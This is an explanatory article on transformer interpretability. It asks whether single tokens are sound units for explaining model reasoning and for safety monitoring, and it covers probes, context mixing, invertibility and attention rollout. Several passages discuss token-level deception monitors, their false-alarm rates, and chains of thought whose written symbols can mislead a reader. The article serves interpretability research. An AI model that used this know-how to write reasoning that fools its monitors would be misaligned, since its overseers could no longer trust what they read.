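# Are Individual Tokens the Right Units for Explaining and Monitoring Model Reasoning?

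## What is stored at each token of a language model's text?

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and continues it one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. For each token, a transformer computes a series of vectors (long lists of numbers). Researchers who want to know why a model produced some output, or whether it is about to do something unsafe, often examine these vectors token by token. An explanation might shade each word of a prompt by its importance. A safety monitor might score each token for deception and raise an alarm when the scores are high.

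Token-level methods divide the text or the computation into tokens, which are convenient units because they are discrete, easy to count and mostly readable. But a transformer copies information between tokens at every layer, so the vectors at one token may hold a lot of information from other tokens. A high score at a token may therefore reflect that information rather than the token itself.

### One phrase through a transformer

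The phrase "the key to the cabinets" can be followed grammatically by "is" because the subject, "key", is singular, even though the nearest noun, "cabinets", is plural.

The text is first split into tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual scheme, which uses a fixed vocabulary of common word segments such as "ing" and "pre". Frequent words get their own entries, and single characters are included so that any word can be spelled. The splits can look odd. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. For simplicity, we treat each of the five words here as one token, at positions 1 to 5.

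The model then looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. Both occurrences of "the" get the same embedding. Many models add a second vector for the token's position in the sequence, which distinguishes the two occurrences and encodes word order. The vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The model then applies a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer updates the vector at every position, first through attention and then through a feed-forward block. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, so a model with 40 layers computes 40 hidden states for "cabinets" alone.

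Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position 5, a head computes a query vector q₅ from the current hidden state. From each position j it also computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ ("key" in this technical sense has nothing to do with the word in the example). The attention weight that position 5 gives to position j is

α₅ⱼ = exp(q₅·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q₅·kᵤ/√d),

where d is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over positions 1 to 5. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head's result is the weighted average Σⱼ α₅ⱼvⱼ. Suppose the weights on the five words are 0.05, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. Then the value vector from "key" has a 60 per cent share in an average that the model is about to store at "cabinets". The numbers are invented, but every head does this arithmetic at every position. A weight is only a share, though. As Ferrando, Sarti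 and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out, it ignores the size of the vector it multiplies, and a small weight on a long vector can contribute more than a large weight on a short one.

After one more matrix multiplication, the model adds the head's result to the vector already at "cabinets" rather than replacing it. This addition is the residual connection. The feed-forward block adds its output in the same way. Leaving aside some rescaling, the hidden state after any layer therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added up to that layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models. The embedding of "cabinets" remains part of this sum unless a later layer adds its negative and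 cancels it. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues prefer that name to "embedding" partly because they believe the vector often reserves some of its dimensions for tokens other than the current one.

The feed-forward block applies the same function to each position separately, so only attention moves content from one position to another. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this division formally. Contextual mixing is the movement of information from other positions into a position's hidden state. Feed-forward blocks still matter to this process because they can transform what attention has moved. After a few layers, the vector at "cabinets" may contain something that belongs to neither noun, such as the fact that a singular subject still lacks its verb.

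Models that write text also apply a causal mask. Before turning scores into weights, the model sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The first "the" can draw only on itself, "key" on positions 1 and 2, and "cabinets" on all five. So the hidden states at "key" are identical whether the phrase continues "to the cabinets" or "of the sonata". Encoders such as Google's BERT, which produce representations of a finished text, have no such mask, so every position can draw on the whole text. Several studies of mixing used encoders, and their numbers may not apply to models that write text.

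Content from different tokens mixes more with each layer. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of "to" takes in content from "key", and that in layer 2 a head at "cabinets" gives a high weight to "to". Content from "key" then reaches "cabinets" through "to", but a chart of the layer-2 weights shows only a strong link between "cabinets" and the preposition. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) therefore distinguishes "embedding attention", the weight on a position's current vector, from "token attention", the weight that ultimately falls on an input word. According to *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), input tokens mix heavily, though a position keeps some of its own identity.

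To choose the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state at position 5 by a matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities and samples from them, or always picks the most likely token if the temperature is set to zero. No other position enters this final calculation, so if a model prefers "is" to "are" because the subject is "key", some information about "key" must already have reached the position of "cabinets". Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which could use only statistics about which tokens tend to follow the current one. After "cabinets", it would presumably favour "are".

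### Three meanings of "token"

After the model samples "is", it appends the word to the text and runs again on six tokens. The word "token" can refer to three things here, and many disagreements about units come from switching between these meanings.

"Token" can refer to three things. The first is the symbol in the text, such as the word "cabinets", which a person can read, delete or replace. The second is the stack of hidden states at the symbol's position, one for each layer, which may hold information from every earlier word. The third is a step of generation, the run of the model that ends with the sampling of a new symbol.

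The model computes a token's hidden states one step after it chooses the token. It chose "is" using the hidden state at the position of "cabinets", and it computed the hidden states at the position of "is" only in the next step, when the word was already part of the text. A monitor that scores the hidden states at a suspicious word is therefore scoring vectors that the model computed after choosing the word. These vectors may still be informative, since they also draw on everything earlier in the text.

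*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) treats generation as the repeated application of one function to a growing sequence. If Sₖ is the text so far, the next text is Sₖ with the model's output for Sₖ appended. On this view, only the symbols persist from one step to the next. In practice, models also keep a cache of keys and values from earlier positions, but the paper notes that the model could recompute everything in it from the symbols. The cache therefore adds no information, but later steps can still use more than what a reader can learn from the symbols. When the model processes the position of "is", its attention heads draw on the hidden states at "key" and "cabinets", including whatever the model worked out there and never wrote down.

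The claim that the token "cabinets" matters for the choice of verb can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. If the claim is about the symbol, it means that a different noun in that place would change the probability of "is", which could be false for a model with perfect grammar. If it is about hidden states, it is almost trivially true, because the model computes its prediction from that position, and overwriting the last vector there will change the output. If the model wrote "cabinets" itself, the claim may instead be about the sampling step, meaning that the rest of the text would have gone differently if the model had sampled "drawer".

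### Chains of thought, probes, attributions and interventions

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. Users can ask for one with a phrase like "let's think step by step", and developers train many models to write one unprompted. The model's layers limit how much it can calculate in a single step, but writing down intermediate results lets later steps build on earlier ones. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. That person might do several calculations mentally before writing down a result, or use private abbreviations, and an onlooker could easily misread the board. Levy and colleagues therefore distinguish "reasoning tokens", the symbols as the model uses them, from "reasoning text", the same symbols as a reader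 of English understands them.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. To build one that reads whether the subject is singular or plural, a researcher collects and labels many phrases like the one above, records the hidden state h at the last noun in some layer, and fits a weight matrix W and an offset b so that Wh + b predicts the label. A flexible enough classifier can fit almost anything, so careful researchers also train the same probe on random labels for comparison. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the vector. Barez and colleagues stress that the model may still not use the property, because hidden states can contain leftover information that no later computation uses.

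An attribution is a score for how much one input or step contributed to a later state or output. Ferrando and colleagues describe two broad families of methods for scoring input tokens. Gradient methods calculate how sharply the score of an output, such as "is", changes with a tiny change in the embedding of an input token, such as "key". Removal methods delete or disturb the input token and measure how far the probability of "is" falls. Both methods give each input token a score, but they don't show how the model got from that token to the output.

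An intervention changes or removes part of the model's input or computation to measure the effect. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "the keys to the cabinets", saves the hidden state at "keys" after a chosen layer, pastes it into the same place in a run on "the key to the cabinets", and checks whether probability moves from "is" to "are". The patch may do nothing in a late layer, because attention has already carried the subject's number to "cabinets". A null result at any layer is weak evidence, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

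### Four tests of a unit

What counts as a good unit depends on the purpose, and at least four different demands are in play.

*Localisation* requires that the content found in a unit belongs there. For a single position, the content must come from that position's own token. If a probe finds the subject's grammatical number in the hidden state at "cabinets", that hidden state fails the test for number, because the information came from "key". The test is harder to apply when a feed-forward block at "cabinets" combines information from several words into something new, because the result originates at that position but is built from information that came from elsewhere.

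*Causal separability* requires that changing the unit alone has a definite effect. Barez and colleagues divide the corresponding requirement in their scheme into necessity (the behaviour gets worse without the component), sufficiency (the component alone sustains the behaviour) and specificity (other behaviours don't change). Mixing makes specificity hard to achieve for hidden states, because swapping the vector at "cabinets" swaps all the information that has gathered in it.

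*Legibility* requires that a person can say what the unit means. Readable symbols can still mislead, as Levy and colleagues show with a constructed example. A program computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from the ones before it, but adds 10 to every value it writes down and subtracts 10 from every value it reads back. Its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Changing the 15 to 16 just before the last calculation turns the final 52 into 54, so the entry causally affects the result, but a reader who takes "15" to mean fifteen has misunderstood it, because it stands for 5.

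*Detection* requires that an alarm based on the unit be accurate without raising too many false alarms. Keeping false alarms low enough is the harder part when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the deceptive ones while flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it flags 90 deceptive and 999 honest. A monitor that scores single tokens must also combine its scores into one verdict on the transcript, so its error rates depend on both the unit and the rule for combining scores.

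A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The altered Catalan record passes on causal separability but fails on legibility. A sentence in a chain of thought can be clear English even if deleting it makes no difference to the answer. A probe on the hidden state at "cabinets" might detect almost without error whether the subject is singular or plural, but anyone who assumed the result was about "cabinets" would have the wrong noun. Barez and colleagues accept detection without an understanding of the mechanism for safety filters, whose job is to flag danger. They do not accept a probe's accuracy as evidence of what the model uses, or as a sufficient basis for judging that a model is safe.

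## How much of what a position holds comes from its own token?

For BERT, published answers range from about a tenth to more than four fifths. The spread comes mostly from what researchers chose to measure.

### Recovering a token and measuring its share

*On Identifiability in Transformers* reports two measurements on the 12-layer base version of BERT. One is token identifiability, the rate at which the token at a position can be identified from the hidden state there. The researchers ran 408 sentence pairs through the model, averaging 58 tokens per pair. For each layer, they trained a function to map a hidden state back to the input vector at the same position. They then found the input vector from the same sentence pair that was nearest to the function's output, and counted a success if it belonged to the right token.

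A linear map recovered a position's own token from its last-layer hidden state for 93 per cent of tokens, against 1.7 per cent for random guessing. Neighbouring tokens were much harder to recover from the same hidden states, especially in deep layers. The test was easier because the search covered only the 58 or so tokens of one input, and because the vectors it matched encoded position as well as the word. But earlier work found that BERT discards much of its information about position after layer 3, so position alone probably doesn't explain the result.

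Hidden Token Attribution, the other measurement, is based on sensitivity. Let xᵢ be the input vector at position i, and hⱼ the hidden state at position j after some layer. The contribution of token i to position j is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖,

where ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which hⱼ changes with small changes in xᵢ, and the bars denote its size. Dividing by the sum over all input tokens makes the contributions add up to one.

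The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. An equal share among 58 tokens would be 1.7 per cent, so a position's own token still contributed about six times that after the last layer. It was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two another token contributed more at 30 per cent of positions. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own input than determiners, prepositions and pronouns did.

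Most of the context came from nearby tokens, and immediate neighbours contributed the most at every depth. Distant tokens contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. BERT must have learned to favour nearby tokens, because attention can reach any position in the input. In a sentence about a business that doesn't fit a company's growth strategy, the early contributions to "fit" came from adjacent words. The late ones came from the object, "strategy", and from a second "fit" in the paired sentence.

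The two results are compatible. If 93 per cent of tokens are identifiable at the last layer and 30 per cent are outweighed by another token, then at least 23 per cent are both. A token is identifiable if it leaves a distinctive trace, however small. Suppose a token's own vector occupies 100 of the 768 entries in a BERT hidden state, and context fills the other 668 with much larger numbers. A linear map that ignores those 668 entries recovers the token perfectly, even though the token accounts for little of the vector. Real hidden states do not separate token and context so neatly, but the map still only has to find directions in which the position's own token stands out. A probe for some other property can use the remaining directions, so high identifiability does not guarantee that the probe is reading the position's own token.

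### Why the figure for a single layer is so different

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, arrived at a much higher own share for the same model. They split the output of one attention block, including its residual connection and normalisation (a rescaling step), into an exact sum of vectors, one for each position that fed into it. The context-mixing ratio at position i is

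rᵢ = ‖cᵢ‖ / (‖cᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖),

where cᵢ is the sum of the vectors from all other positions, and sᵢ is the vector from position i itself. A ratio of one half would mean that context and the position's previous content have equal weight.

The average ratio was 18.8 per cent in BERT-base and 16.2 per cent in RoBERTa-base, a related encoder. Attention weights alone would give about 97 per cent for BERT, because heads give most of their weight to other positions. But the heads tend to shrink the vectors they process and often give their largest weights to short vectors. The residual connection then adds this small result to a much longer vector, and normalisation reduces attention's share a little further.

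Even if the mixing ratio is low in each layer, little of the original token may remain at the end, because the losses compound. If every layer kept 81.2 per cent of what a position held and replaced the rest with context, the original token's share after 12 layers would be 0.812¹², or about 8 per cent. That is close to the 10.7 per cent from Hidden Token Attribution, but the match is partly luck, because the two measures differ even after one layer. The gradient measure assigns 69 per cent to context after the first layer, while the highest mixing ratio that Kobayashi and colleagues recorded for any token in any layer of BERT-base was 61.3 per cent.

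Some of the remaining gap comes from how the measures are calculated. Hidden Token Attribution measures the size of each other token's effect, then adds the sizes. The mixing ratio adds the vectors first and then takes the length of the sum, so vectors that point in opposing directions cancel. For example, the lengths of 57 unit vectors in random directions add up to 57, but the sum of the vectors has a length of about 7.5. The measures also leave out different things. Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient ignores the size of the input vector, while their own ratio ignores the feed-forward block.

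The methods agree more closely on which words draw most on context. In BERT-base, positions of frequent words had higher mixing ratios than positions of rare words. This fits the gradient measure, under which determiners and prepositions, which are frequent, had low own shares. The pattern with word frequency was stronger in BERT-large but disappeared or reversed in smaller versions of the model.

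### Removing one source at a time

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes a more basic criticism of the ratio. In layer 12, the ratio counts all the content already accumulated at "cabinets" as the position's own, including whatever came from "key". A low ratio shows that one layer changes the mixture only slightly, but the mixture could still contain little of the original word.

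The paper's alternative is Value Zeroing, which intervenes on a single layer to measure how much position i relies on position j. A researcher runs the layer normally and records the output at i, then replaces the value vector at j with zeros in every head and computes the output at i again. The score is the cosine distance between the two outputs, which measures how far apart their directions are. The researcher leaves all queries and keys unchanged, which preserves the attention weights. Deleting token j altogether would change those weights too, and the score would then combine the loss of j's content with the effect of redistributed attention. Because the outputs come from the end of the layer, the score also reflects the feed-forward block.

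The researchers tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" calls for "do" rather than "does", so a good measure should show that the blank draws on "pictures". In every layer of BERT, Value Zeroing gave such cue words a larger share of the total score than other context-mixing measures did. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.

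A second test used probes to predict, from the hidden state at the blank, whether the missing word should be singular or plural. The probes tended to do better in layers where Value Zeroing gave the cue word a higher score. The rank correlation was 0.65 before the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the task and 0.64 after. The correlations for Kobayashi and colleagues' measure were only 0.12 and 0.17, and those for gradient-based scores were strongly negative. All of these correlations are across the layers of one 12-layer model, so they rest on very few data points.

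In the third test, the researchers blanked out each input token, measured how much the probability of the correct word fell, and compared those falls with the scores combined across layers. Value Zeroing did best of the methods, but its correlations were only 0.26 before fine-tuning and 0.31 after. It is better at finding the relevant source than at predicting how much the final answer depends on each word. It also can't measure how much of what a position holds comes from its own token, because zeroing a value vector leaves the residual connection untouched.

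### Erased word pieces in decoders

All of these figures come from encoders trained to fill in blanks. As Kobayashi and colleagues note, that training rewards BERT for reproducing the words it can see, so preserving them is useful. Decoders, which generate text, are trained to predict the next token, so preserving the current one is presumably less useful.

Measurements on GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI decoder, suggest that much of what a position holds comes from other tokens. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) splits the model's hidden states into the token's embedding and a contextual part. The embedding has a constant length of about 3.1, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. If that value holds at layer 23, the contextual part has a component of roughly −3.4 along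 the embedding, enough to cancel it. But some of the contextual part's growth comes from feed-forward blocks processing the token itself, so that growth overstates how much came from other positions.

A position loses information about its own token most sharply at the end of a multi-token word or name. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe predicted the token at a position, or one nearby, from the hidden state at that position. On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", it collapsed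 within the early layers. Llama-3-8b, with a vocabulary four times as large, showed the same pattern.

Feucht and colleagues interpret this token erasure as a by-product of the model combining the pieces into a representation of the whole word or name. They also used it to look for the model's own units. Their erasure score for a sequence of tokens averages the drop in the probes' confidence between layers 1 and 9, and subtracts any drop for tokens outside the sequence. They cut 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring sequences and kept those that recurred. Llama-2-7b yielded about 1,800 sequences, and 44.9 per cent of them were multi-token words or named entities. For Llama-3-8b the share was only 5 per cent, though the list included plausible phrases such as "gold medalists". The method missed nearly all of the multi-token words and names in the text, so it isn't yet usable for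 dividing text into units.

Erasure alone doesn't show that the model uses a whole-word representation. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) provides causal evidence from models that receive words one character at a time. The hidden states at the characters' positions come to encode the word's identity. The researchers removed only the direction associated with that word from those positions. Performance fell substantially even when they did this in early layers, where the models had recovered only about a quarter of the words. In such cases a token-level explanation mislabels the hidden state, for example as "astern" when it is closer to representing "northeastern".

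A token's identity can also fade when there is no word to absorb it. In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) put pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or two different years, into otherwise identical sentences. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the hidden states of the paired tokens stayed very close through most layers and separated only near the end. Jaiswal and colleagues argue that a distinction is permanently lost once the middle layers erase it, but their measurements suggest that those layers had not erased it. Under a causal mask, the two runs are identical at every earlier position, so a late layer can separate the two tokens only by amplifying a difference that still exists between their hidden states.

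### Does one hidden state identify the whole text?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a decoder is injective, meaning that it maps different prompts to different hidden states at the last token.

The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. A transformer's operations are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this distance is either zero for all parameter values or zero only on a set of them that has no volume. It can't be zero for all of them, because some parameters separate the prompts, for instance by making one head attend almost entirely to the first token on which they differ. Random initialization therefore has zero probability of giving both prompts the same final hidden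 state, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't move the model into the zero-volume set. An engineer can still make two prompts match deliberately by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two last-token hidden states grew from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.620 in the last.

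Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the text exactly, but it needs the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It starts at position 1 and tries tokens until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then keeps that token and moves on to position 2. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in an average of 28 seconds. SipIt uses each hidden state to identify only one token, since it has already recovered all the earlier ones. Recovering a whole prompt from the last hidden state alone should be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work.

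The result has two limits that matter for long texts. It covers only inputs made of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers aren't invertible for arbitrary input vectors, because attention, normalisation and other operations can give the same output for different inputs. The theorem also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. There are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, so some of those texts must share a hidden state. Many prompts and chains of thought are longer than that, though nearly all possible texts of that length are gibberish, and the collisions may never matter in practice.

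Researchers have recovered much less than the whole text from a single hidden state. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that passes one last-token hidden state to a second language model, which reconstructs the passage. From 16-token passages, it recovered roughly half of the tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B, a word-overlap score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages, but the reconstructions preserved the topic much better. For example, one original listed 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, and its reconstruction had 14 films and the 80th awards. Performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues paired hidden states with unrelated passages, which shows that the second model wasn't just guessing plausible text. A better decoder might recover more.

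Other measurements also suggest that hidden states have limited room for information about earlier tokens. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B, which is roughly how much they vary across 262,144 texts. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) appended the same human-written text to two different prompts and measured the difference between the hidden states. After t tokens of shared text, the difference was roughly proportional to t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the shared text becomes ten times as long. The variation due to the shared text stayed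 about constant, so the prompt's effect became harder to detect, although it never reached zero.

### What invertibility implies for units

Given injectivity, calling a token "erased" should mean that a simple method, such as a linear probe, can no longer recover it, not that the hidden state has no trace of it. The probes of Feucht and colleagues had to identify a token from one hidden state with a single linear map, without the preceding text. SipIt uses the preceding text and can run the model on every candidate token. It recovered every token in a set of 10-token prompts from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, even with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits. Whether a simple method can recover a token still matters, because most probes are linear and the model's own attention heads also begin with linear maps.

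Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". This is partly true, because if a probe fails to find a property of the prompt, missing information can't be the cause, at least within the limits of precision. But injectivity makes a successful probe less informative. If the hidden state at "cabinets" determines the whole phrase, it also determines whether the second word has an odd number of letters. That doesn't show that the model represents the number of letters in "key", or uses it to choose a verb. The same is true of any property the text determines, so "this position contains information about X" is true for almost every X and doesn't distinguish one unit from another.

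The model may not use everything a hidden state preserves. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes hidden states as functionally lossless copies of the input, but it measures their role in prediction with Fisher information, which identifies the directions in which a small change to the hidden state most alters the next token's probabilities. Two prompts can have distinct hidden states that differ almost entirely in directions with little effect on the prediction. This measure covers only the next token, and later positions may use the same hidden state for something else.

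According to the theorem, every hidden state after the first position in principle identifies all the earlier tokens, so no such position holds only its own token's content. This counts against single positions as units for localisation, but it doesn't favour a larger unit, since a sentence's hidden states also carry the text before the sentence. The theorem is more encouraging for detection, because a monitor at the last position could in principle find evidence from anywhere in the text. Whether a probe of practical size can find that evidence has to be tested, and the reconstructions by Zhao and colleagues suggest that it will do better with the general topic than with a particular number or name.

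## Can attention rollout and attention flow trace a position back to its sources?

Attention rollout and attention flow use only the attention weights to estimate how much each input token contributed to a hidden state higher up in the model. Both identified the important words when applied to a small encoder trained on one grammatical task. They did much worse on a larger encoder, and in decoders they tend to greatly overestimate the first token's contribution.

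### From attention weights to sources

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema, introduced attention rollout and attention flow. Both methods start from a graph in which every position in every layer is a node. An edge joins each position to every position it draws on in the layer below.

Attention weights alone would leave out the residual connection. Let W be a layer's matrix of attention weights, averaged over the heads, with one row for each position. If V holds the vectors that enter the layer, the output is roughly V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Halving W + I makes each row add up to one again, so the edge weights become

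A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Rollout treats these weights as proportions. If "cabinets" takes 35 per cent of its content from "to", and "to" had already taken 25 per cent of its content from "key", then 0.35 × 0.25, or 8.75 per cent, of the content at "cabinets" came from "key" along that path. Adding up all such paths is the same as multiplying the matrices. For a model with l layers, the rollout is

R = Aₗ · … · A₂ · A₁,

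and row i of R gives the share of each input token in the final hidden state at position i.

Attention flow treats the same weights as edge capacities. It finds the largest amount that could travel between a hidden state and an input token if no edge carried more than its capacity and every node in between passed on exactly what it received. A path can therefore carry no more than its smallest weight, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

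Take the three tokens "key to cabinets" in a decoder with two layers. Suppose that in layer 1 "key" attends only to itself, "to" has the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), and "cabinets" has (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). In layer 2, "cabinets" has the weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Mixing in the residual connection gives these rows:

- A₁ at "key": (1, 0, 0)
- A₁ at "to": (0.25, 0.75, 0)
- A₁ at "cabinets": (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)
- A₂ at "cabinets": (0.05, 0.35, 0.6)

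Three paths lead from "cabinets" after layer 2 down to the input "key", through the layer-1 states of "key", "to" and "cabinets". Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, which gives 0.05 + 0.0875 + 0.06 = 0.1975. Flow adds the smallest weight on each path, which gives 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.40.

| Source of "cabinets" | Raw weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow | Flow, normalised |
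|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0.10 | 0.1975 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "to" | 0.70 | 0.4425 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| "cabinets" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

If attention weights are mixing proportions, the rollout value of 0.1975 means that about 20 per cent of what "cabinets" holds after two layers came from "key". This is twice the raw weight in layer 2, because much of the content from "key" arrives indirectly.

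The flow value of 0.40 is the most that could travel between "key" and "cabinets" if no other token used the same edges. The method calculates this limit separately for each token, so the three limits add up to 1.65. Dividing each limit by that total makes the tokens easier to compare, but the results still don't measure how much each token supplied.

### The original evidence

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on sentences cut off before the verb, where the model had to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They trained a transformer with six layers, eight heads per layer and no causal mask, and it was right 96 per cent of the time. An extra token called CLS collected the information for the answer. For 2,000 test sentences, they replaced tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer as each token's blank-out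 score. They then compared these scores with the importance each method assigned to the tokens as sources of CLS.

At the last layer, the rank correlation with blank-out scores was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, respectively. Flow's correlation with blank-out scores had already reached 0.70 by layer 3, where rollout's was 0.51.

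But the raw weights in layer 1 already correlated at 0.69 with the blank-out scores. Attention in that layer acts directly on the input vectors, before any mixing, so its weights refer to input tokens. Rollout and flow corrected the weights of the higher layers, but on this task the results were hardly better than the raw weights of layer 1.

A second test used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Across 100 examples, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The standard deviation across examples was about 0.2, so the advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention was slight.

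### What the edge weights leave out

Rollout assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection for convenience. Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that context contributes an average of about 19 per cent in an attention block of BERT-base, far below one half. An error in the split grows because rollout multiplies it through every layer. If attention gets a weight of 0.2 in the example above, the rollout at "cabinets" changes from (0.20, 0.44, 0.36) to (0.07, 0.23, 0.71), and the word itself becomes the main source.

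In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate attention weight for each layer from the geometry of the model's vectors. They compared the resulting rollout profile with the measured influence of tokens at each position, in 30 combinations of decoder and dataset. The average distance between the two was 0.09, against 0.62 for rollout with no residual connection. Rollout with the usual half-and-half split did about as badly as rollout with none. Because the profiles are averages over many texts, they show only that the corrected method roughly captures the typical influence of early, middle and late positions, which is easier than finding the right word in one sentence.

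Averaging over heads can hide the source that decides the answer. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer". The classifier put the probability that the sentence was positive at 1 per cent, which rose to 59 per cent when they added a smiling emoji. In the flow averaged over heads, "killer" still ranked as the most important word and the emoji had little weight. When they calculated flow for each head separately, some heads gave the emoji a flow of 1.0. Single-head maps are also flawed, because each layer combines the outputs of all its heads before the next layer uses them.

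A large attention weight may also move very little content, but rollout and flow count the whole weight as a transfer of content. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* describes a common pattern in which early tokens attract high weights but have short value vectors. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports that sinks add nearly the same thing to a head's output at every position, so their contribution acts as a constant offset and carries little information about the text.

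Both methods also ignore the feed-forward blocks. Because every edge weight is positive or zero, neither method can represent contributions that cancel each other.

### Why decoders favour the first token

In a decoder, the first position can attend only to itself, so any share that rollout traces to it stays there through all the layers below. If the example model had 12 layers that all used the matrix A₁, rollout would attribute 94 per cent of "cabinets" to "key", and the figure would be the same for any other words in those positions.

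In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for attention without residual connections. As the number of layers grows, the rollout at every position converges to the first token, regardless of the text. The proof assumes limits on the size of the model's weights and relies on the fact that softmax never makes an allowed attention weight exactly zero. Herasimchyk and colleagues extended the result to models with residual connections. A fixed split between attention and the residual connection, such as half and half, slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, attention's share must shrink fast enough from layer to layer that the shares have a finite sum.

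Real models have a limited number of layers, and their measured influence doesn't collapse. In the decoders Herasimchyk and colleagues studied, early and recent tokens both tended to matter more than those in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a similar pattern for models before any training. The residual connection produces a spike at the last token, and the causal mask produces a tail towards the earliest tokens. So some of the emphasis on early tokens is real, but standard rollout exaggerates it.

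Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and recommended normalising by the number of positions that each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues added a similar correction to attention flow, so that every token would get the same score if all the attention weights were equal. Even then, the first token contributed the most for every input, both in GPT-2 and in DialogPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. Metzger and colleagues suggest that DialogPT may have learned this from very short Reddit posts. But GPT-2 showed the same pattern without that training, and attention sinks would explain the pattern in both models.

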